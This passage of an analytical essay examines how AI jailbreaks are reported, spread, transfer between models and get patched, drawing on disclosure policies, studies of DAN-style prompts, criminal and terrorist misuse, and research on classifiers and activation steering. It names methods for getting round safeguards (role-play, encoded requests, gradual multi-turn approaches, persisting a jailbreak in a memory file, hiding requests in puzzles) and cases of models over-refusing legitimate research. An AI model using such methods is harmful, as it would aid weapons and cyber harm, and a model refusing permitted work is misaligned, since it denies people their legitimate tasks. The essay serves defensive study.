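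Depletion therefore seems to occur, at least in well-maintained programs, but slowly. Half of OpenBSD's original flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. OpenBSD still benefited, because at least 61% of its code was unchanged at the end of the study. A frontier model rarely stays the newest for even a year. Developers may reuse its classifiers and the collected examples of attacks for its successor, but the successor has new abilities and weaknesses, so much of the testing has to start again.

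### Which assumptions carry over to jailbreaks?

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson lists the conditions under which more testers help the defender as much as the attacker. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and programmers must fix them immediately.

Jailbreaks are certainly numerous enough. Researchers including Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models they tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite this result in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an argument about how companies handle jailbreak reports.

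But many of those jailbreaks must be related, since they share ingredients, and related flaws can help either side. Anderson gives the example of stack overflows, a family of bugs in which a program writes more data into memory than it has room for. Attackers benefited first because they could search for the whole family with one tool. Later, defenders built protections into compilers, the programs that translate source code, and stopped many overflows at once. Defenders fared worse with the security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined these processors for two decades. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

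If jailbreaks come in families, a developer that patches the whole family gains far more from each report than the defender in Anderson's million-bug example. That advantage disappears if the developer patches only the reported prompt. How much a typical patch covers therefore matters more than the number of testers.

People also don't search for jailbreaks at random. Anderson observes that testers paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people with a reason to break the product. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, which left students in Germany with no legal way to watch it, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. A chatbot that refuses something many harmless users want may give skilled people a similar reason to attack it. But a product can seem reliable after one person tests it extensively and then fail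 quickly for another, so a developer does benefit from having many different testers.

Immediate repair is the least realistic condition. One study of IBM's mainframes found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's own team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

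*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* observes that attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities, but rewriting code to remove them helps only defenders. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) summarises Shevlane and Dafoe's related point that publishing a flaw helps defenders less when solutions are hard to distribute. A company can easily distribute a fix for a chatbot that runs on its own servers. The bottleneck is getting the finder's report to someone who can act on it.

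### Who accepts a report?

In the idealised model, if people who report what they find do only a tenth of the testing, the developer removes jailbreaks as if it had a tenth of the users, while everyone keeps looking for jailbreaks. In the long run, people find ten times as many a month as they would if everyone reported. In this model, persuading more of the existing testers to report helps the developer more than any limit on the number of users.

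Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers offering any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both run bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades the submission by criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

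Such programmes attract capable people, as the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers showed, but only those who will accept the terms. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the comments on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, and one person with relevant interests wrote that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Anyone who declines, or whom the company rejects, has no official place to report a dangerous biological jailbreak.

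Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 quite differently. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, and warn other developers whose models are affected. Anthropic set up this channel after the US government reportedly had the model suspended, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains its openness better than any difference in danger. That is plausible, but there is also a case for more caution with biology, because defenders have fewer ways to use a published finding.

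The cyber channel pays nothing. Anthropic has written that a lack of legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks is a risk, because people who find them may sell them to criminals instead. By that reasoning, the company has let anyone report jailbreaks but removed one of the main reasons to do so.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and points users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One is a thumbs-down button with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and another is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it may not lead to action. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works.

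Google is right that a jailbreak is harder to repair than an ordinary bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if repairs are usually slow, that is a poor reason not to collect reports, because the engineers working on long-term fixes need examples of the attacks they are trying to stop.

Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address for safety problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, used it to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

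Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs show that the developer had been negligent. But companies would be just as silent if they were neglecting their inboxes. Either way, a company that ignores reports still faces the attackers among its users and benefits little from the free testing that other users do.

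### The case for secrecy

Even critics of confidentiality agreements agree that someone who finds a working jailbreak should not publish it before the developer patches it, because anyone who learns of it can use it until then.

Chatbot developers also have a stronger reason than most software makers to keep a jailbreak secret after patching it, because a published jailbreak may work again with different wording or on another company's model. They have good reason to vet testers, too, when the test consists of getting a model to help with weapons. Publishing detailed grading criteria would show attackers which answers the company considers most useful to them.

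But if a jailbreak also works on other models, their developers need to hear about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the bounties' terms don't clearly allow the finder to tell them. An agreement that keeps jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed also hides how long the fix took. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to give a successful attack a low grade and keep it private. Anderson saw the same behaviour among sellers of security products, who often shipped a patch only after television publicity forced them to.

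Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers. Withholding the prompts and answers would keep most of what makes a jailbreak dangerous from the public. Agreeing on how general a description must be would be harder, since a skilled reader can sometimes reconstruct a technique from a summary.

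Both critics have a stake in the outcome. Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored, and FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Gleave's experience is still useful evidence, because FAR.AI has contacts that most outsiders lack. Developers listen to its findings, but they dispute how serious the flaws are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

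For the near term, the two also recommend that developers publish their grading criteria, accept reports year-round and share jailbreak data with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already has an agreement for sharing such information, but how much its members use the agreement is not public.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would check the identity of people submitting jailbreaks, grade every submission by the same criteria, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish an account of it and collect a bounty funded jointly by the companies. The clearing house would also publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time each company took to fix them.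 Those figures would be the first public measurements of r and T in Little's law, at least for reported jailbreaks.

The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988, is the model for this. It practises coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the developer has had time to fix it. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

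AI companies may have less reason to respond than software companies do. According to Ozment, in 2005 the center normally gave vendors 45 days before it made a flaw public. Research he reviewed found that the prospect of publication made vendors produce patches sooner. No responsible body would publish a working method for getting weapons advice just because a company had missed a deadline. A clearing house for jailbreaks would therefore have to press slow companies another way, most likely by publishing their repair times.

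## How do jailbreaks spread, and how long do they keep working?

Most people who use a jailbreak copy it from a forum, a chat server or an acquaintance, and some change the wording before passing it on. A copy doesn't count as a new jailbreak in the formula N = A × p × T, but it lets more people use an existing one. A small change of wording can also increase T, the time a jailbreak keeps working.

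### The prompts of 2023

The fullest record of how jailbreaks spread is old, dating from roughly ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites for exchanging prompts and two existing datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, mainly by the labels users had given them. The title refers to DAN, an early jailbreak that told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now".

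The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted just one. Only 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared nine each on average, which is at most about 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks. The most persistent account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Shen and colleagues then sorted prompts that shared much of their text into 131 groups, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suspect that people copy and adapt the prompts that work and drop the rest. That is probably part of the explanation, but a group that lasts longer also has more time to grow.

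A jailbreak's popularity was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. In a sample of 129 prompts from the small families, 16 worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5, and the sample's average success rate was only slightly below that of the large families. A developer that watched only the popular jailbreaks would have missed these prompts.

### From forum to shop

A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. The first DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and by 9 February people were posting variants on other forums and on Discord.

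A family of jailbreak prompts called "Anarchy" took much longer to spread from Discord, reaching the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The delay may have been deliberate, because Discord users were asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, where they might attract attention. Posting a jailbreak on Reddit makes it visible to far more people, including the chatbot's developer.

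From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts. Some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors could use both without copying anything.

Criminals have since turned the same idea into a business. On 13 March 2026 a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim shared methods on a cybercrime forum that supposedly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026), which draws on research by the security company Cato. Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026) reported that by July Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Other criminals were by then testing the method and passing it on, according to Antipov's *Кому Claude,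 а кому — соучастник* (2026). Customers of such a service don't need to know any jailbreaks, and the seller has a financial reason to find a new one whenever the old one fails.

### What an update does to old prompts

Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. But a prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so they also tested jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. They used 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained the prohibited answer.

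| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Large families, average prompt | Large families, best prompt | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 87% |

The June version barely affected the jailbreaks, but the November version stopped most of them. By November, asking a question plainly worked much better than adding a typical jailbreak. The model even refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. OpenAI had evidently made the system recognise the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the user was asking for.

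This recognition depended heavily on wording. When the researchers altered a tenth of the words, the score of the best prompt from the large families rose from 48% back to 86%. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a blocked prompt's original score. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period. Any particular jailbreak loses its effect as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness remains. Attackers first told the model to ignore its instructions, then moved to role-play, and later to disguised text and long conversations that approach the forbidden subject gradually.

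Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count of prompts in circulation for 2025 or 2026, but there is newer evidence on how well jailbreaks keep working. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. The methods generally worked less well on newer models, most clearly within a single series. Larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak because they are better at following the complicated instructions that some jailbreaks contain. Developers have had the best chance to train against published methods, so methods kept private may lose effectiveness more slowly.

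Another way to measure turnover is to train a detector once and see how quickly it goes out of date. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Their detector, trained on the first month of data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly.

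Jailbreaks may evolve faster than this suggests. Piet and colleagues drew many of their examples from archived copies of the website JailbreakChat, choosing each day's jailbreaks in proportion to users' votes. This favoured older prompts, which had had more time to collect votes, and Shen and colleagues found that the site stopped adding new prompts after May 2023. The experiment also assumed that attackers were not trying to fool the detector, but people who sell jailbreaks would try to.

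### Transfer between models

A jailbreak transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was written for. On the one website that recorded which model each prompt targeted, about 90% of the 2023 prompts were for ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model. Shen and colleagues tried 55 prompts from the large families on six models. The prompts' effect was clearest for questions about illegal activity, because nearly all the models refused these questions when asked directly.

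| Model | Question alone | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| PaLM2 (Google) | 13% | 49% | 85% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 11% | 47% | 97% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 7% | 53% | 90% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 77% | 77% | 89% |

Dolly usually answered even without a jailbreak, so its last column is weak evidence about transfer. On the other models, prompts written for ChatGPT worked almost as well as on ChatGPT.

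Newer research suggests that jailbreaks carry over less uniformly between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 prompts on a collection of models. Only 151, or 4.7%, worked at least nine times in ten on every model, while 6.7% hardly ever worked on any. The remaining 89% worked on some models and not others, or worked only some of the time. A reliable jailbreak was more likely to carry over between models that shared a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer then trains to behave as a chatbot. Training the models on different data reduced carry-over by only about a further two percentage points.

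If a developer builds its next chatbot on the same base model, more jailbreaks will therefore probably carry over from its old chatbot than from a competitor's. The 4.7% figure understates the risk, because an attacker can try all the prompts and keep the 151 that work.

Transfer lets a discovery outlive one company's patch. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models, and each company takes half a month on average to block it. If the repair times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption for random waiting times, the last repair comes on average after

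0.5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.9 months

so the jailbreak lasts almost twice as long as it would against one company. If the third company takes a year, the jailbreak lasts at least a year, however quick the other two are. An attacker can also use the unpatched model to practise new wordings, then try them on the patched ones.

### Claims on launch day

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish their findings on the social network X instead of accepting a bug bounty's confidentiality terms. The best known, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, posts claimed jailbreaks of new models soon after their release, often with screenshots of the models' answers.

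A screenshot shows at best that a model gave one answer once. To confirm a universal jailbreak, somebody else has to repeat it on a range of prohibited requests and get an expert to check the answers. The expert check matters because *JailMeter* found that a model may agree to help and then produce something that does not do what the attacker asked. Shen and colleagues likewise counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question, not if it merely described the subject.

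Claims on crime forums are no more reliable, since users can profit from a reputation there. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records a 10 June 2026 post in which a Russian-speaking user, d4rm3an, claimed to have extracted and bypassed Claude Fable 5's system prompt within a day of the model's release. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Reading it may help an attacker, but does not switch off separate safety classifiers. The user also claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions on security topics, which would be more serious if true.

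Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered cases the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic had found no malicious use of Fable or its Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's answers. d4rm3an's claim could still be true, since the method might have worked without Anthropic noticing or without anyone using it for a crime, but the findings suggest that boasts on launch day are a poor measure of harm.

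### Terrorists and criminals

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge has given the most detailed account of terrorists' use of chatbots, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Members of both main factions had used chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to design explosives, identify captured weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

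They learned jailbreaking from visiting instructors, much as they had learned to use drones. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists held training sessions where they handed out laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. Specialist units then managed accounts and paid subscriptions, took questions from commanders, and switched accounts when a company blocked one. A count of jailbreak prompts on Reddit would not include any of this activity.

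Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the group's methods work against current safeguards. Former fighters may credit the chatbot with improvements that had other causes. But members of two rival factions described similar training, so their accounts are hard to dismiss as one person's exaggeration.

The evidence in the Russian cases comes from seized or observed activity rather than people's memories. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who posed as an American patriot on Telegram and began using AI in September 2025. He got Google's Gemini to store his jailbreak in a memory file, which it reloaded at the start of every session, so he did not have to jailbreak it again. With Gemini's help, he wrote posts, ran servers and guessed passwords, using 73 access keys that were probably stolen. He broke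 into 29 website administrators' accounts and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet.

State spies have used Claude too. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts apparently belonging to Russian-speaking criminal groups that were developing password stealers and programs for controlling victims' computers.

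### How much of it needed a jailbreak?

Some misuse clearly did not require a jailbreak. One former Boko Haram member told Juelich that a user could simply ask how to build a bomb "and then it tells you how", according to ADF Magazine. Other requests were for general information that a chatbot would give anyone. The Telegram fraudster spent much of one 16-hour session on server maintenance and debugging, and spies can divide an operation into programming tasks that each look ordinary.

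Other uses did depend on getting past refusals. Boko Haram's trained users had methods for when a chatbot refused a request, and Trim's product was built on jailbroken models. Safeguards also seem to drive some criminals away. In June, *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026) reported that hackers were avoiding ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in large numbers.

The published cases don't show what percentage of misuse needs a jailbreak. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable and new, not typical, and Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. If most misuse needs no jailbreak, patching jailbreaks faster will prevent only a small part of it, and developers would do more good by refusing more plain requests or catching suspicious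 accounts sooner.

### The missing repair times

No public record gives the time that each jailbreak took to fix, so no measured figure can replace the half-month in the earlier examples.

The available dates give only a rough range for how long a jailbreak worked. If somebody posted a prompt on 8 January 2023, and it worked on the June version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the November one, it lasted between five and ten months. The tests also don't show when OpenAI first learned of the prompt, so a slow repair looks the same as a fast repair of something the company discovered late.

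A proper record would need at least three dates for every jailbreak: when it first worked, when the developer heard of it and when it stopped working. Companies that receive reports have the second date and could test for the third, but they would have to agree on what counts as no longer working. OpenAI's November update blocked most of the well-known prompts as posted. Someone testing only the posted wording would record those jailbreaks as fixed, but someone who also tried changing a few words might not.

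## How is a jailbreak patched, and what does the patch cover?

If a developer patches only the reported prompt, reworded versions still work, as many did after OpenAI's November 2023 update. To block those too, the developer has to work out what they have in common with the original. The developer usually confirms the report, generates variants of the attack, retrains a classifier or the model on them, checks that harmless requests still get through, and deploys the result.

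### From report to repair

Checking a reported jailbreak takes more than one or two attempts, because the same prompt can fail several times and then work. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a prompt that, according to the security company Mindgard, got prohibited images from SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be accurate, since a jailbreak that works once in 20 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

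Developers also look for jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Anthropic's safeguards plan combines classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. The offline classifiers can be slower and use more compute because no user is waiting for them.

The developer then needs more examples of the attack, because a classifier trained on a single prompt may recognise little beyond that prompt's wording. Engineers have a language model write more prompts that apply the same trick to different requests.

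Retraining a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the chatbot's main model. The classifier is smaller, and retraining it leaves the main model unchanged, so engineers mostly need to check what the new classifier blocks. If it blocks too much, they can switch back to the old one. Retraining the main model can change its answers on any subject, so the developer has to retest its other abilities.

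A retrained model gives wider protection, however, because its new refusals apply in every product built on it, including those without a classifier. It can also refuse requests in categories that no classifier covers. A developer can patch the classifier first and save the examples for training the next model.

Even a classifier can take a while to change properly. Anthropic spent several weeks on the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which was meant to let more harmless requests through. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained it and checked the result. A patch for one jailbreak can probably skip rewriting the rules, but it still needs the final check.

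A company that runs the model on its own servers can deploy a patch easily, but knowing whether the patch works is harder. If 300 further attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts succeed. The developer may also be too easily satisfied. After Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, two US agencies judged the changes inadequate and further fixes followed, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

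### A thousand imitations of one attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea of patching a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Outsiders had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. The researchers, who included Anthropic staff, suggested that developers focus less on building a defence that withstands everything and more on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

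In a method called jailbreak proliferation, a language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new jailbreak in the same style for a different prohibited request. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each type of attack and used them in five kinds of patch.

| Patch | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on new variants |
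| Retrained classifier | The classifier that screens requests gets further training on the attacks | Best on both, with very few extra refusals |
| Embeddings | A simple statistical model sorts requests by numerical summaries of their text | Much weaker on new variants |
| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks next to each request | Held up better on new variants than text patterns did |
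| Added instructions | A language model writes text to add to the user's request | Sometimes better on new variants than on familiar attacks |

Peng and colleagues compared the patches on a benchmark they built from six published types of attack. One type hides the request in a code, and another leads up to the forbidden subject over several messages. The patches protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier screening its requests.

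The researchers gave each patching method a few successful attacks of every type and then ran two tests. The first applied the same attacks to new prohibited requests. The second also changed the attacks, for instance by switching to a different code. To measure false positives, the researchers used real questions to ChatGPT from a public collection filtered for inappropriate content.

Retrained from one example of each attack type, the classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of new variants by 93.6%.

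The imitations accounted for much of this. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks in the two tests combined succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 imitations per type, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40%, though attacks succeeded more often after some of the upgrades in between.

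### Familiar attacks and new variants

The gap between the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions shows that the classifier learned something about each type of attack but also relied on details that an attacker can change. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time before the patch. If both reductions apply, the original then works about 0.2% of the time and a new variant about 3.2%. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs about 330 attempts with the original or about 21 with a variant.

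This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 3.2% could also mean that most variants never work and a few work nearly always, which would be worse for the developer because an attacker who found a reliable variant could keep using it and share it.

The second test was also fairly easy for the classifier, since every new variant came from one of the six attack types it had trained on. It measured how well a patch handles variations of known attacks. Someone who invents a seventh type gets through until the developer notices and makes another patch.

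A patch for one prompt only shortens T in the formula N = A × p × T. A patch for the whole family also lowers p, and may even stop jailbreaks that their finders have kept secret. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that monitoring helps most when well-meaning finders use the same strategies as malicious ones.

Later work has extended the method. In a 2025 study of how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, Piet and colleagues found that regularly retraining it on newly detected attacks greatly reduced the number it missed. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic generates the examples before release, so the classifier is trained on many attacks before any user tries them.

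Rapid repair can begin only after a jailbreak has succeeded, and better training cannot change that. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. Even a patch within the hour is too late if one answer is enough to cause great harm, but the delay is tolerable if a serious attack needs weeks of the chatbot's help, since the patch may arrive halfway through.

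### Mindgard and the image generators

Mindgard's dealings with OpenAI show how a repair can look to outsiders. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to get sexualised images of real and fictitious people from ChatGPT. Mindgard discovered the method on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February.

By June, Mindgard had a jailbreak that produced graphic sexual and violent images. OpenAI added protections after the BBC asked about it, but Mindgard's researchers said they then found other ways to produce such images. In July, they reported that the same technique worked on Grok. SpaceXAI did not answer Axios's request for comment.

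According to Axios, the prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. That makes it hard to patch, because a filter on requests may not catch it. The developer can block that wording, but users can then try other innocent wordings. Checking each finished image catches more but also risks blocking medical illustrations and scenes from horror films.

Mindgard's claim to have found other routes is plausible, but it doesn't show that the patch failed. If the new routes took the researchers ten times as long to find as the original, OpenAI had made progress, but if they took an afternoon, the patch probably covered little beyond the reported prompt. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, so it would help if testers routinely published how long they took to find a jailbreak before and after a patch.

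According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), the new image generator's safeguards have the same foundations as its predecessor's, with additions for new risks.

### The price of a broader block

Blocking everything that resembles an attack also stops legitimate work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens. This happened during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents.

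Such mistakes are hard to avoid in biology because legitimate work can look the same as dangerous work. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Because attacks are so rare, a patch with even a tiny error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 use a certain jailbreak. A patch that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of all other requests will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or about 105 for every attack it stops.

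The errors can also accumulate. If a developer made 20 separate patches a month, and each blocked a further 0.01% of harmless requests, the service would be refusing an extra 2.4% of them after a year. Peng and colleagues kept the overall refusal rate about the same by adjusting the classifier's threshold, the score at which it blocks a request. But if the refusal rate is fixed, the classifier has to get better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or the developer can block the new attack only by letting something else through.

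Companies also have commercial reasons to limit refusals. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because frequent refusals would block health researchers. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and some received step-by-step instructions. The executives' concern was legitimate, as the CDC's experience with Claude shows, but OpenAI's models were evidently answering some dangerous requests while also refusing some legitimate ones.

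The measured false-positive rate also depends on the questions used to test it. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on everyday conversations with inappropriate content removed, and they had trained the classifier on conversations from the same collection. A patched system could pass that test and still refuse legitimate questions from a virologist.

### Repairs inside the model

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of damage in a study of activation steering, a repair that requires no retraining. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that is associated with refusing, and push the activations that way so that the model refuses more.

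To find real failures to repair, the researchers put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models. They kept the 50 clearest failures from each model, checking by hand that the answers gave practical help. For every failure, they generated 29 similar prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five were harmless requests with the same structure as the original, and five were harmless requests that reused its alarming words.

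They then tried four steering methods on four small models. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every request. CAST does so only when the activations match a certain pattern, AdaSteer varies the strength of the push according to how harmful the request appears, and AlphaSteer learns an adjustment designed to leave ordinary requests alone. The table averages the results over the four models. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

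| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts refused | Change in exam score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7 |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6 |
| AST | 90% | 48% | −16 |
| CAST | 73% | 20% | −1 |

AST stopped the most harmful prompts but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. The results for CAST show why a general exam is a poor test for side effects. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, CAST lowered the exam score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts that the model answered fell by 26 points. The exam missed most of this damage because few of its questions resemble a jailbreak.

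The refusals of harmless requests had different causes. With AlphaSteer, the same Llama model rarely refused harmless requests because of alarming words, but it often refused those structured like the original attack. A developer that tested only harmless requests with alarming words would have missed most of these refusals.

The models were small and the experiment did not include retrained classifiers, so the percentages don't apply to a patch for ChatGPT or Claude. The test would be useful for any kind of patch, because it checks the requests most likely to be affected. Canesse and colleagues leave open what happens when a developer makes many repairs to one model. The repairs may interfere with each other or together cause the model to refuse many harmless requests.

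### Can a filter ever be complete?

In *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues give three arguments that no amount of patching can produce a filter that stops everything.

One argument that filters can't catch everything comes from the theory of computation. A chatbot can write programs, and no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do when it runs, so a filter can't always tell whether a program does something forbidden. A second argument is that if a user can get the model to write its answer in a code that only the user can reverse, the filter receives only gibberish. The third is that a user can split a forbidden task into permissible questions and combine the answers.

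*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a similar conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety and the model itself has to judge what it is being asked. The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computation to solve and cannot be solved faster by using more computers at once. Suppose an attacker hides a request in a puzzle that the chatbot has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot tell a puzzle containing a dangerous request from one containing a cake recipe, so it has to block both or neither.

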